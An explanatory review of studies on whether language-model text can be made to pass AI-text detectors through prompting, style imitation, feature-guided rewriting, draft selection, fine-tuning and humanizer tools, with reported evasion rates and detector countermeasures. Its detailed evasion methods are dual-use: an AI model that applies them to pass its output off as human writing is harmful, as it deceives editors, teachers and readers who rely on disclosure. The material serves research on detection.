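Most people who use a language model to write can't retrain it and control only the prompt, the text they give the model before it writes. They can ask for prose that sounds human, list habits to avoid, or provide samples of one author's prose and ask for new text in that style (style imitation). In controlled tests, only style imitation has got more than a handful of texts past the best detectors, mostly in scientific writing.

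### Asking for prose that sounds human

In September 2026, Dhingra and Pruthi used Claude Opus 5 and Pangram 4 to test the simplest approach, adding an instruction to write like a person and avoid the usual signs of AI prose. Opus did 100 tasks of each of four kinds, with and without the instruction.

| Task | Text rated AI, normal | Text rated AI, told to sound human | Quality, normal | Quality, told to sound human |
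|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Following exact instructions | 96.5% | 97.0% | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Health questions | 100% | 100% | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Answers based on a document | 13% | 31% | 0.82 | 0.67 |

Depending on the row, the quality score measures whether a story is coherent, whether an answer follows every instruction, how well a health answer meets a checklist, or whether the document fully supports the answer.

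Pangram rated all the text in the stories and health answers as AI with or without the instruction. For answers based on a document, the AI share more than doubled with the instruction. It was low without it because Opus had copied much of its wording from the documents. Perhaps Opus used more of its own words when told to sound human, which would also explain why fewer of its answers stuck to the facts in the document.

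Dhingra and Pruthi also let Opus check its drafts with Pangram, up to 15 times per text, on 30 story tasks and 30 health tasks. Pangram still rated 96% of the story text and all of the health text as AI. An instruction in the prompt apparently cannot remove the style that post-training leaves, even when the model can check its drafts with the detector.

Pangram also prepares for such requests. In February 2026, Thai reported that version 3.2 did roughly three times better than version 3.1 on an internal test of texts by a model told to add mistakes and evade detection.

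### Lists of habits to avoid, and readers who know the habits

Even unsteered models can easily fool ordinary readers. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants correctly distinguished AI-written self-descriptions from human ones 50% to 52% of the time, which is about chance. Professional experience with a type of text doesn't help much. In a study covered by the review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones.

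Experience with language models makes people much better at spotting AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine freelancers to judge whether AI had written non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. The four who rarely or never used language models for writing caught 57% of the AI articles but also flagged about half of the human ones. The five who used models for writing all the time caught 93% of the same AI articles and flagged 4% of the human ones, though nobody had trained them or told them which answers were right. Over five rounds of 60 articles, their majority vote was wrong about one of the 300 articles.

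In the last round, Russell and colleagues tested a list of habits to avoid. They paid the five experts to write down the clues they looked for, compiled these into a guide, and gave it to OpenAI's o1-pro with instructions to write 30 articles that would get past someone using it. The same five experts then judged the articles, so o1-pro had been given its judges' own clues. The table shows the share of o1-pro's articles that each judge caught.

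| Judge | Plain request | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five expert readers | 97% | 100% |
| Pangram | 100% | 90% |
| GPTZero | 77% | 47% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 87% | 23% |
| Binoculars | 73% | 7% |

The list was very effective against the perplexity-based tools at the bottom of the table and fairly effective against GPTZero. It got three of 30 articles past Pangram and none past the experts' majority vote. Individual experts were less reliable than the majority. One, who took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, identified none of the 30 as AI-written. The others became less confident and mentioned vocabulary less often when they explained a correct verdict.

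Other signs remained. For example, the model had learned to avoid made-up names, but it gave people titles such as "Dr." far more often than human journalists do. A list covers only the habits that somebody has noticed, and a model that avoids those habits may pick up new ones.

A perfect score on 30 articles is consistent with experts missing up to one in ten. The test also used o1-pro, which dates from December 2024, and seems not to have been repeated with models from 2026. Still, it shows that a text can get past some detectors and look artificial to a person who reads a lot of AI prose.

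### Epoch AI's test of style imitation

In June 2026, Epoch AI ran the most useful test of style imitation. It chose 99 established writers, 33 each from blogging, fiction and science, and took five passages of about 500 words from each writer. All 495 passages came from copies archived before 2022 or from scientific papers published before then.

Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each received five passages by an author and wrote a new piece in the same style, on a subject the model chose. Epoch AI then reduced that subject to a plain request, such as one for a story about a lost dog, and the same model answered it without seeing any samples. This produced 297 imitations and 297 plain texts on matching topics. Epoch AI removed titles and headings so that the detectors couldn't rely on them. GPT-5.5 tended to write 50% more than requested, so Epoch AI shortened its longer texts.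 It also cut the last sentences of other passages so that an abrupt ending wouldn't distinguish GPT-5.5's texts from the rest.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plain texts missed | Imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.3.2 | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 (11%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 (18%) |

Writing samples made the imitations noticeably harder to detect, but all three detectors still caught more than four in five of them. Originality.ai had the highest rates of both false negatives and false positives, and 16 of its 19 false positives were fiction.

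The average hides most of what matters to a user. Of the 33 imitations in each cell below, Pangram missed:

| Genre | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blogging | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Scientific writing | 4 | 5 | 16 |

Gemini's scientific passages account for more than half of the misses. Without them, Pangram's miss rate would be 5%. Pangram missed 48% of these passages, but there were only 33, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 66%.

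Twelve of Pangram's 30 misses and six of GPTZero's 32 were verdicts of "Mixed", which Epoch AI counted as misses because a model had written the whole passage. These misses matter less if an editor looks more closely at texts labelled "Mixed".

### Why scientific imitations pass more often

All three detectors did worst on the scientific imitations, missing 24% to 29% of them, so the cause is probably not peculiar to one detector.

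Scientific writing follows strict conventions, which may leave less room for a model's own style to show. These conventions can't fully explain the result, because Pangram caught all 99 scientific texts that came from plain requests. But a plain request about a scientific topic may produce something closer to an encyclopedia entry than to a research paper. Five passages from real papers show the model how researchers in that field write, which may make its prose hard to distinguish from theirs. Pangram 3.3.2 also missed about a third of the journal abstracts that Nakajima and Mizuno had models rewrite, and those models were also working from a researcher's text.

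In fiction, a detector can use narrative choices as well as style. *StoryScope* (2026) compared stories by people with stories that five language models wrote from the same 10,272 prompts. A classifier that used only narrative choices achieved over 97% of the performance of one that used more features. A model can copy an author's sentence rhythms and still make the narrative choices typical of models. In Epoch AI's test, the model also chose the subject, so it made every decision about the story. But the *StoryScope* stories averaged about 5,000 words, and a 500-word passage has room for far fewer narrative choices.

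### Imitation by copying

Pangram missed three to four times as many scientific imitations by Gemini as by the other models, and genre doesn't explain the difference. Gupta and Ishihara's November 2026 study, *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, suggests another reason. They had six models imitate 100 Amazon reviewers, working from three of each person's reviews at a time. They measured similarity with a network that places texts by the same author close together. Two real reviews by one person were 0.20 apart on average, and reviews by different people were 0.37 apart. An imitation counted as successful if it was less than 0.265 from the author's reviews.

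Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 2.5%, Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never. Gupta and Ishihara then checked how much of each imitation was taken verbatim from the samples. Gemini's 200 reviews from the simpler of two prompts contained 743 sentences that exactly matched a sentence in the samples, an average of 3.7 per review. The other prompt forbade copying, but the number fell only to 690.

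People normally reuse some of their favourite phrases, and the real reviewers had 58 exact matches between one half of their reviews and the other. Most of the models reused an author's phrases less than the author did, which also makes an imitation less accurate. Gemini reused them far more than a person would, sometimes keeping a sentence and changing the product.

Epoch AI tested a later model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and did not report how much of its text came from the samples. If it copies in the same way, some of the passages that Pangram "missed" contained human sentences. "Mixed" would then be the right verdict for those passages, and Epoch AI's stricter count would wrongly treat it as a miss. Copying would also make the imitations easy to expose, since anyone with the author's published work could search it for the sentences.

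Copying may also have affected the strongest result for style imitation. In *Who Can You Hide Behind?*, Ameen, Rafat and Islam (2026) used Gemini to rewrite 991 AI-written answers to everyday questions, giving it a writing sample from one of 55 well-known authors for each rewrite. QuillBot's AI detector gave the originals a median AI score of 100% and the rewrites a median of 0%.

This result is less impressive than it sounds. QuillBot's detector had already given 269 of the originals a score below 20%, so it was missing many plain AI texts. The originals had a median length of 92 words and the rewrites 428, so Gemini must have added a lot of new material. Ameen and colleagues did not measure whether the rewrites kept the meaning of the original answers. They also did not compare the rewrites with ones made without a sample, or with a sample from an unnamed author, so we can't tell whether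 the author's style contributed to the drop. They have no record of which version of Gemini they used.

They measured copying by counting the five-word sequences that each rewrite shared with its sample. Rewrites that shared more than a fifth of their sequences with the sample scored 1.5% on average, while those that shared less than a twentieth scored 15.2%. Both are far below the originals' average of 67.9%, so word-for-word copying explains only a small part of the drop. Close paraphrase of the sample would not show up in this count.

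The scores also varied widely between authors. For ten authors, every rewrite scored 0%, but for six the average stayed above 50%. Most of those six write explanatory prose about science, ideas or policy. Epoch AI, by contrast, found that explanatory scientific prose was the easiest to get past a detector. Ameen and colleagues suggest that QuillBot's detector may classify measured exposition as AI text whoever wrote it. Running the detector on the authors' own prose would have tested this.

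### Resembling an author and passing as human

Famous writers are a special case, because a model's pre-training data probably includes much of their work. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) used 400 mostly unknown people. Models wrote from a summary of a real text by each person, with either five samples of that person's writing or none. The table gives the share of the models' texts that GPTZero labelled human.

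| Type of text | GPT-4o, no samples | GPT-4o, five samples | Gemini 2.0 Flash, no samples | Gemini 2.0 Flash, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 20.5% |
| Emails | 0.1% | 16.9% | 1.9% | 54.3% |
| Forum posts | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 20.8% |
| Blog posts | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 18.7% |

Samples again helped Gemini much more than OpenAI's model. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPTZero was better at recognising OpenAI's models, but copying may also explain the difference. Increasing the number of samples from two to ten made little difference.

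The researchers also trained a separate classifier to judge whether two texts have the same author. It matched 95% of GPT-4o's news imitations to the right journalist, although GPTZero labelled almost none of them human. The classifier also matched 93% of the articles that GPT-4o wrote without any samples, so it was mostly recognising the journalist's topics. For blog posts, where style counts for more, it matched only 19% of GPT-4o's imitations to the right blogger, though it was about 91% accurate on human texts. These models rarely captured a private person's style.

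These models are from 2024 and 2025 and are now well behind the best, but Gupta and Ishihara's results with models available in January 2026 suggest that the problem persisted.

### Informal tests and deliberate searches for weak spots

The controlled studies allowed one attempt per text, except where Dhingra and Pruthi let Opus check its drafts. A real user can look at the detector's verdict and try again, possibly with another model.

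In an informal test from 2026, an amateur gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the same excerpts of Socratic dialogue and asked for a new dialogue in that style. Pangram rated Claude's text 94% AI at first, 83% after small punctuation edits, and 100% after some wording changes. It rated GPT-5.4's text 63% AI at first and entirely human after further revisions by the model. It rated GPT-5.4's imitation of a well-known blogger 76% AI.

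This is an anecdote about three texts, and the result may depend more on when the test was run than on the method. *Hitting a Moving Target* found that Pangram 3.2, the current version when GPT-5.4 came out, also missed two thirds of that model's scientific abstracts. A short text may also pass by luck. The tester in the anecdote found that Pangram's verdict on the opening of an essay, at least part of which was AI-written, flipped four times as the excerpt grew from 53 to 193 words, each time with high confidence.

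Indicator's audit was more systematic, with 2,154 samples. The 86% pass rate in its adversarial set doesn't apply to ordinary essays or articles, because the reporter designed that set around a type of patterned text that Pangram tended to misjudge. The reporter came away "relatively impressed" with how well Pangram withstood the attacks, but more worried about people who treat its verdicts as final.

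### Newer models and newer detectors

Epoch AI's test used a detector that Pangram has since retired and models that their developers have since replaced. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of style imitation with Pangram 4 or the models of autumn 2026.

Indirect evidence suggests that Pangram has become better at detecting imitations. In *SnapJudge*, Pangram 4 missed about half as many AI-written passages from mathematical papers as version 3.3.2. These passages resemble the scientific ones that accounted for most of the misses in Epoch AI's test. If the same improvement applied to imitations, the miss rate for science would fall from 25% to around 12%. That is a guess, and newer models may also have become better at imitation.

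The newest models still have recognisable styles when nobody steers them. Desai and colleagues collected stories, news articles and op-eds by 34 models, the latest from October 2026, and asked other models to name the company behind each one. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly identified the company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to Opus's explanations, GPT hedges its claims and often uses aphorisms, Claude's stories end quietly and return to their opening, and Gemini relies on intensifiers and dramatic adjectives.

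Editors can now also check a text with a general model, which makes it harder to pass AI writing off as human. Gemini 4 Carbon was as accurate as Pangram 4.1 on plain AI text, but it is unknown whether it would catch the imitations that Pangram misses.

### Whether a text that passes is any good

A passage that Pangram labels as human is still useless as a health answer if the advice is wrong, or as a summary if it departs from the source. None of the imitation studies measured how many texts both passed and served their purpose.

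The problem is most serious in scientific writing, where imitation works best. In Epoch AI's test, the models wrote scientific passages on subjects they chose themselves, with no experiment behind them, so any new measurements or findings must be invented. Epoch AI was testing detectors and had no reason to grade the content. A scientist who needs to report real results would give the model much less freedom, and the 48% miss rate might not hold under those constraints.

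In their study of everyday authors, Wang and colleagues compared each generated text with the original text that the model had been given in summary. On a standard measure of similar meaning, the imitations written with samples scored 0.75 to 0.78, about the same as texts written without them. Samples therefore don't seem to make a model stray from its topic, but the measure is too crude to detect a wrong date or an invented quotation.

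Instructions can also make a model's output worse. Dhingra and Pruthi found that Claude Opus 5 gave less reliable answers when it tried to sound human, and it still didn't pass. When o1-pro wrote articles with a list of habits to avoid, it apparently replaced stock words with strange ones. One expert noticed wheat that "stores" a lineage and genes that are "honed".

Copying is a different kind of failure. A product review made of another customer's sentences may pass as human because a human wrote them, but it describes an experience with some other product. A student or journalist who submitted copied text might also avoid an accusation of using AI, but the plagiarism could be proved.

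A text that fails to pass as human is not necessarily bad. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites a study in which readers guessed the origin of poems correctly less than half the time and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty. Pangram rated all of Opus 5's short stories as AI, and another model judged all of them coherent. A user who cares mainly about quality may do best to leave the model's style alone and disclose that they used a model.

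## Whether a model can monitor its own style

To monitor its own style, a language model has to recognise AI prose in a finished text, identify the features that mark it as AI-written, and write without them. By late 2026 the best models were very good at recognising AI prose and fairly good at explaining their judgments. They were much worse at using this knowledge to change their own writing.

### Recognising AI prose

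Desai and colleagues traced how quickly models became better at recognising AI prose. They gave the same request to 72 models released between July 2024 and November 2026, using 860 documents from 24 public datasets of essays, news, fiction, peer reviews and other writing. GPT-4o (August 2024) correctly judged whether a person or an AI wrote the wording 55% of the time, when guessing would get about 50%. GPT-5.2 (December 2025) reached 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) reached 94%.

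More capable models were better at this. Across 61 of the models, the share of documents for which a model identified the source of both the wording and the ideas had a correlation of 0.94 with a general index of capability. Exposure to AI prose may also have helped, since newer models train on a web that contains far more of it.

On the full collection, Gemini 4 Carbon matched Pangram 4.1 on fully AI-written texts. Texts that a model had written from a person's ideas or merely polished were harder, and even Fable 5.2 recognised the AI wording in only 81% of them. The study had a co-author at Pangram and received free credits from the company.

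### Recognising its own text

A model can recognise a text as AI-written without knowing that it wrote the text. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Every model then judged every text.

When asked whether they had written a text, the models averaged 82% accuracy on the short texts and 72% on the long ones, below the 90% they would have scored by always answering no. When they had to pick the writer from a list of all ten models, they were right about 10% to 11% of the time, roughly chance. On the longer texts, 98% of their guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of the texts. GPT-5 once ruled itself out as the writer on the grounds that OpenAI had not released GPT-5 yet.

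*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises conflicting results from earlier studies. Panickssery and colleagues found that models had some ability to recognise their own text, and that the better they were at it, the more they favoured that text. Davidson and colleagues used different prompts and found that models chose the answer they rated best, regardless of its source. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes another study, in which the assistant version of Llama-3-8B recognised its own text in various tasks but the base model did poorly.

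A year after Bai and colleagues' study, the best models could usually name the company whose model wrote a text. Fable 5.2 did so for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but only 35% of those from eight other companies' models. But when naming the exact model, Claude Opus 5.5 did not correctly identify any of the 24 released in 2026, including itself. It usually named an older model from the same company.

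GPT-5's mistake suggests that this happens because a model learns about other models mostly from text published before its own release, when hardly anything by or about it is online. It can therefore recognize how Claude models write without recognizing its own style. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon were all slightly worse at identifying their own company's texts than those of the other two large companies. Opus 5.5 attributed 84% of its own texts to Anthropic, and all of those by the older Claude Opus 5.

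To monitor its style, a model only needs to recognise a draft as AI prose, which the newest models can do. It probably doesn't matter much whether the model knows that the draft is its own.

### Naming what gives a text away

Desai and colleagues also asked the models to list their evidence, with quotations. They then compared the explanations that two models gave for the same text. Let *G* be the number of points that both models made, and *U* the number that only one of them made. The overlap is

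$$\text{overlap} = \frac{2G}{2G + U}$$

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reached the same verdict on the wording of 97% of 2,854 documents, and the average overlap in their evidence was 0.76. Two models that share four points and make three others between them would have an overlap of 8/11, or 0.73. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol agreed less about which evidence had decided the verdict, with a score of 0.63. Opus 5.5 judged which points matched, but two people checked a small sample and mostly agreed with it.

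Some of the models' explanations also match earlier research on AI writing. They treat hedged claims as a sign of AI wording, openly stated morals as a sign of AI ideas, and precise technical detail as a sign of human ideas. The researchers chose these matches as illustrations, so they don't show how often the explanations agree with the research.

A model's explanation can also cite evidence that seems to have had little effect on its verdict. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Opus 5.5 argued that a date in the text showed it was written before language models were widespread. The researchers changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents that mentioned a year. For Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon, this changed at most four verdicts on the wording, no more than changed when the same request was run twice.

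Recognising AI wording doesn't seem to depend on explaining it. In a test on about 5,500 documents, GPT-6.1 Sol judged the wording correctly 88.3% of the time when it only had to answer and 89.8% when it also had to give its evidence. A model that uses its own explanation to revise a draft could therefore remove the signs it mentions but leave others that influenced its verdict more.

### Lists of habits and self-revision

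Wikipedia's volunteer editors keep a page called "Signs of AI writing", which lists vague generalities, inflated claims of importance, a promotional tone and words such as "delve" and "pivotal". In January 2026 a plugin called Humanizer turned this page into instructions for Claude on what to remove from a text. Tech Brew's *AI can write fast, but sounding human is harder* describes a small trial in which Claude wrote about 50 words on artificial intelligence and the plugin revised them to be more concrete and conversational. GPTZero still rated the result 100% AI. The plugin's list of changes said the em dashes had been replaced, but they hadn't been.

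One very short text is weak evidence. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a controlled test of a similar list. They first built detectors whose reasons people can read. To do this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that translates the internal activity of a larger one into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Another model then described each feature in words, such as "the word thorough". They kept the features whose descriptions best predicted where those features would be active, and trained a simple classifier on them. They also built versions that used all the features.

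Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite revised 5,000 AI-written texts to sound human, 2,500 from a broad collection and 2,500 from a set of peer reviews. The table gives the share of previously caught texts that passed after revision, for nine detectors that used all the features.

| What the rewriting model received | Texts that then passed as human |
|---|---|
| A plain request | 0–9% |
| Examples of human text | 0–15% |
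| A list of well-known AI habits | 5–31% |
| The detector's own features, one round | 3–63% |
| The detector's own features, three rounds | 20–97% |

The list of habits worked better than a plain request against all nine detectors, but it never got a third of the texts past any of them. These detectors are small, and the researchers did not test Pangram, so the percentages may not apply to commercial tools. The model was also revising text by other models, mostly older ones.

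Xia and colleagues had seven models each write a text, criticise it for not sounding human enough, and revise it. Each model then compared the result with a human-written text on the same topic. It stopped if it judged its own version the more human of the two, and otherwise revised again, up to three times. This produced 84,000 self-revised texts, including abstracts, news articles, product reviews and answers to questions.

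Self-revision made little difference to detection accuracy. The researchers trained small detectors on texts from one kind of request and tested them on texts from the others. Only the request that included three human samples caused a large drop in accuracy, to between 80% and 89%. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, when most models were still poor at recognising AI prose, so they may have approved drafts that a model better at recognising it would have rejected. The experiment should be repeated with a model like Fable 5.2.

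People also leave many of these habits in place. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants edited AI drafts to match their own style. They removed 23% of the 254 em dashes and used five times as many contractions as the drafts. But they seldom removed words such as "exploring" and "guiding", which appeared dozens of times in the AI drafts and at most once in texts that people wrote from scratch. Few readers would notice that "guiding" is too common, whereas the em dash is a well-known sign of AI.

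### Why recognising a style is not enough to avoid it

One possible explanation is that a model chooses one token at a time, while style depends on patterns across the whole text. Suppose people use a certain construction in one sentence out of 50, and a model uses it in one out of ten. In an article of 100 sentences, a person would use it about twice and the model about ten times. Each of the ten uses may be a good choice in its own sentence, even though ten in one article looks artificial.

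This is partly true, but it can't be the main obstacle. Base models also choose one token at a time, yet Pangram labels most of their text human. A model revising a finished draft has all of it in context, but self-revision barely helped in Xia and colleagues' study. Some signs are also local. The strongest features in Dugan and colleagues' detectors for peer reviews were often active on only one or two tokens. For example, one use of colons after bold headings appeared in 11 human reviews and more than 54,000 by GPT-4o. These reviews were unusually easy to classify, so other kinds of text may depend more on overall patterns.

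Removing one habit may also introduce another. When o1-pro tried to avoid a list of habits, it replaced stock words with strange ones. In one informal test, a few changes of wording raised a text's AI score. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reports that after a humanizer rewrote peer reviews that people had written and a model had polished, Pangram flagged slightly more of them as AI and GPTZero flagged far more. Tech Brew suggests that if every chatbot avoids the same words and constructions, the avoidance could become a sign of AI.

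Dugan and colleagues' results, by contrast, suggest that a model can remove signs of its style without replacing them with new ones. They had a model remove one feature at a time and change as little else as possible. The targeted feature changed more than the others on average, and important features affected the detectors' verdict more than unimportant ones. When the model removed many features at once, the verdict often changed to human, which would have been unlikely if new signs had replaced the old ones. However, these detectors could respond only to features they already used. A new habit would not affect the verdict until someone retrained the detector on it, as companies like Pangram regularly do.

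A third explanation is that the reviser has the same preferences as the writer, because both are the same model. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured how uncertain models are about the next token as they read a text. The measure is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here *pᵢ* is the probability of each possible next token. If only two tokens are possible and they are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. If their probabilities are 90% and 10%, it is about 0.47 bits. Post-trained models had lower entropy when reading their own text than when reading other models' text. Entropy was lowest when a model both wrote and read the text as the default assistant. A model's own prose therefore tends to lead to continuations to which the model already assigns high probability. The same habits shape the new phrase when the model replaces an old one.

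Models also apply these preferences when they edit other people's writing. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people wrote essays about self-driving cars, and models edited them in response to human feedback. The edits often removed colloquial phrases, anecdotes and examples, and made the essays more neutral or more positive about the technology. A model that revised its own draft this way would remove the kind of detail that makes a text look human.

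Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon still identify their own companies' texts almost as often as those of the other two large companies, so shared preferences don't stop a model from recognizing its own style. Those preferences instead affect what the model writes. This fits the earlier finding that removing one internal direction, which a request to sound human leaves in place, makes many assistants' writing score as far more human on Pangram.

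The explanation with the best direct evidence is that classifiers use features that aren't on any list of habits. When the rewriting model was given the list of well-known habits, it changed 37% to 39% of the words. It changed only 6% to 29% in a single round when given the detector's own features, yet more texts passed for seven of the nine detectors. For GPT-4o's peer reviews, 29% of the texts passed one detector after the list-based rewrite, which changed 37% of the words, and 38% passed after the rewrite based on the detector's features, which changed 7%. Most of the changes prompted by the list were evidently irrelevant to the detector.

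Some of the missing features are common in human writing but rare in AI writing. In the peer reviews, the strongest signs of a human writer included "seem" used to express an opinion (in about 60,000 human reviews and 1,133 AI ones) and "see" used to direct the reader to another passage (42,744 and 755). A list of habits to avoid can't supply these features, because they are missing from the draft.

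Detectors can rely on different features even when they train on the same texts. Xia and colleagues found that the use of "it" was more closely linked to one type of detector's performance than to another's. A list of patterns to avoid that works against one detector may therefore fail against another. Nobody has a complete list for Pangram, because the company itself doesn't fully understand which patterns its network uses.

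These explanations are compatible. Most likely, a model misses many of the features that matter, and when it does find one, its preferences limit the replacements it writes.

### Rejecting drafts until one passes

A model that recognises AI prose almost perfectly might not need to understand its own style. It could write many drafts, classify each one, and keep the first that looks human, which would avoid the problem of revision.

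Some evidence suggests that a model uses the same knowledge to recognize a style and to write in it. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts, without sample comments, and had it write two comments in the style of each. Opus 5.5 then tried to name the account being imitated. It succeeded for 45% of the accounts that it had said it knew well and whose real comments it had also identified. The rate was 4% for accounts that it had said it knew but whose real comments it had failed to identify. However, the same model wrote and judged the imitations, and the researchers did not test whether the comments would pass as human.

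Choosing among drafts helps only if the model's mistakes overlap with the detector's. Suppose a model writes 10,000 drafts, and that both the model and an outside detector let through 300 of them. If their mistakes are independent, only nine drafts get past both:

$$10{,}000 \times 0.03 \times 0.03 = 9$$

The detector would then catch 97% of the 300 drafts that the model accepts, the same share as without selection. If 150 of those drafts got past the detector instead, it would catch only 50%.

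In Desai and colleagues' test on 1,000 news articles from November 2026, Pangram 4.1 labelled 188 as AI. Of those 188, Opus 5.5 called 23% human, Gemini 4 Carbon called 22%, Fable 5.2 called 5%, and GPT-6.1 Sol called none. A "human" verdict from Opus 5.5 would therefore be a poor guarantee that Pangram will agree. Sol would be a safer judge, but it might label nearly everything an assistant writes as AI.

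The model must also sometimes write a draft that passes. If the detector misses a share *m* of its drafts and the drafts are independent, it takes 1/*m* drafts on average to get one through, even with a perfect judge. With Pangram 4's advertised miss rate of 0.34%, that is about 290 drafts, which would cost only about $8 to judge with Sol. Gemini 3.1 Pro's imitations of scientific writing got past an older version of Pangram nearly half the time, so about two drafts would be enough on average.

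But drafts by the same model tend to resemble each other, so all 290 may fail. In the closest test, by Dhingra and Pruthi, Opus 5 could check its drafts with Pangram itself. Pangram still rated nearly all the text as AI, even though a model can't have a better judge than the detector it is trying to pass. Opus had only 15 checks per text, far fewer than 290, and it could revise a draft instead of starting afresh, so the result doesn't rule out success with a much longer search. But it does show that a good judge isn't enough when almost all of the model's drafts fail.

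A model that searched through many drafts and kept only those it judged human might also choose the ones with mistakes. In one of Desai and colleagues' examples, Fable 5.2 correctly identified a story's wording as human because of its "non-idiomatic and ungrammatical slips", such as "mistook greatness with size".

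## Retraining, rewriting tools and the limits of detection in principle

Prompting a model does not change its internal numbers, so its output keeps most of the style that detectors pick up. Fine-tuning changes those numbers by training a finished model further on a small, specialised set of texts. It is harder than writing a prompt, but it has become cheap, and OpenAI has sold it as a service. A user can also leave the model unchanged and have a second model rewrite its text.

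### Fine-tuning on one author's books

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning for literary prose. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 famous authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. For each author, the models received 20 samples, a description of the style and an outline of the content. Writers from top American graduate writing programmes did the same task for $75 an excerpt. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, and each copy wrote one excerpt.

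| Excerpts | Number | Pangram flagged | GPTZero flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 150 | 0% | 0% |
| Prompted models | 150 | 97% | 91% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | 30 | 3% | 0% |

With 30 fine-tuned excerpts, 3% is a single text, and the true rate could be as high as 17%. A threshold lower than the strict 0.9 the researchers used might also have caught a few more. They replaced the occasional excerpt that copied the author or left out requested content, and they had errors corrected before the test. But none of this plausibly explains a drop from 97% to 3%. Copying is also unlikely to explain it, because the excerpts shared little wording with the authors' originals.

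In blind comparisons, readers with graduate training in writing strongly preferred the human writers' excerpts to those from prompted models. After fine-tuning, the same readers chose the AI excerpt about 58% of the time for quality and 74% for closeness to the author's style. For 516 general readers, the figures were 70% and 80%. The human excerpts were also imitations, so the study doesn't show that readers would prefer the AI excerpts to the original work of an author such as Han Kang.

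The trained readers tended to prefer prompted excerpts with lower Pangram scores, and clichés accounted for about 16% of this link. After fine-tuning, clichés accounted for almost none of it. Fine-tuning on human prose seems to have removed much of the assistant style that detectors pick up.

The median cost was $81 per author, including generating 100,000 words of raw text, and the highest was $276. The human writers would have charged $25,000 for a manuscript of that length, though the AI figure excludes the work of turning excerpts into a publishable book. Readers liked the AI excerpts about equally well whether the author had written a lot or a little, and one author had only two books.

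The models in this experiment date from 2024, and the detectors are older than Pangram 4, which may do better.

### Rewriting tools

Humanizers are meant to achieve the same result for any text, without a separate model for each author. Pangram (2025) describes two kinds. Simple ones replace words with synonyms and add errors in spacing and punctuation. Others are language models fine-tuned to paraphrase in a human style. The simple kind produces "tortured phrases", such as "bosom peril" for "breast cancer" and, in one student essay, "Martin Luther Ruler, Jr." for "Martin Luther King, Jr."

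*Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* tested a more sophisticated tool. The researchers took a base model, whose text tends to look human to detectors, adapted it lightly for paraphrasing, and had it rewrite AI passages repeatedly. With more rewriting, Pangram and GPTZero rated the text as more human, but its meaning drifted further from the original. For the same loss of meaning, the tool evaded both detectors better than the other rewriting methods tested. The whole project took about 300 GPU hours and $200 in OpenAI fees, not counting the detectors.

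The loss of meaning matters more than the scores suggest. GPT-5-nano, a small language model, rated how well each rewrite preserved the original, from 0 to 10. A news item about police officers who had built an offensive sandcastle during a training exercise scored 8 after one round of rewriting, although the new version attributed the sandcastle to a "rural crime unit" that the original didn't mention. Pangram still gave this version a 0% probability of being human, so a user would have needed further rounds, each of which could add more false details.

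### Training detectors on humanized text

Detector companies can also buy humanizers and train on their output. *Pangram can now detect AI humanizers* (Masrour, 2025) reported that Pangram had examined 19 humanizers and retrained its detector on text from the better ones. The share of humanized text it caught rose from 73% to 94%. GPTZero caught 35% of the same texts and Binoculars caught 30%.

*DAMAGE* (2025), the company's paper on this work, argues that a classifier should learn to give a text the same label before and after humanizing, rather than learn humanized text as a separate genre. Suppose an AI paragraph mentions breast cancer and a humanizer changes this to "bosom peril". A classifier that learns to label both versions AI has to use features that survive the rewriting, such as the order of the points, and these may also survive other tools. If it learned to associate "bosom peril"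 with AI instead, it would catch only tools that write such phrases. The company reports that its detector caught text from humanizers it had not been trained on.

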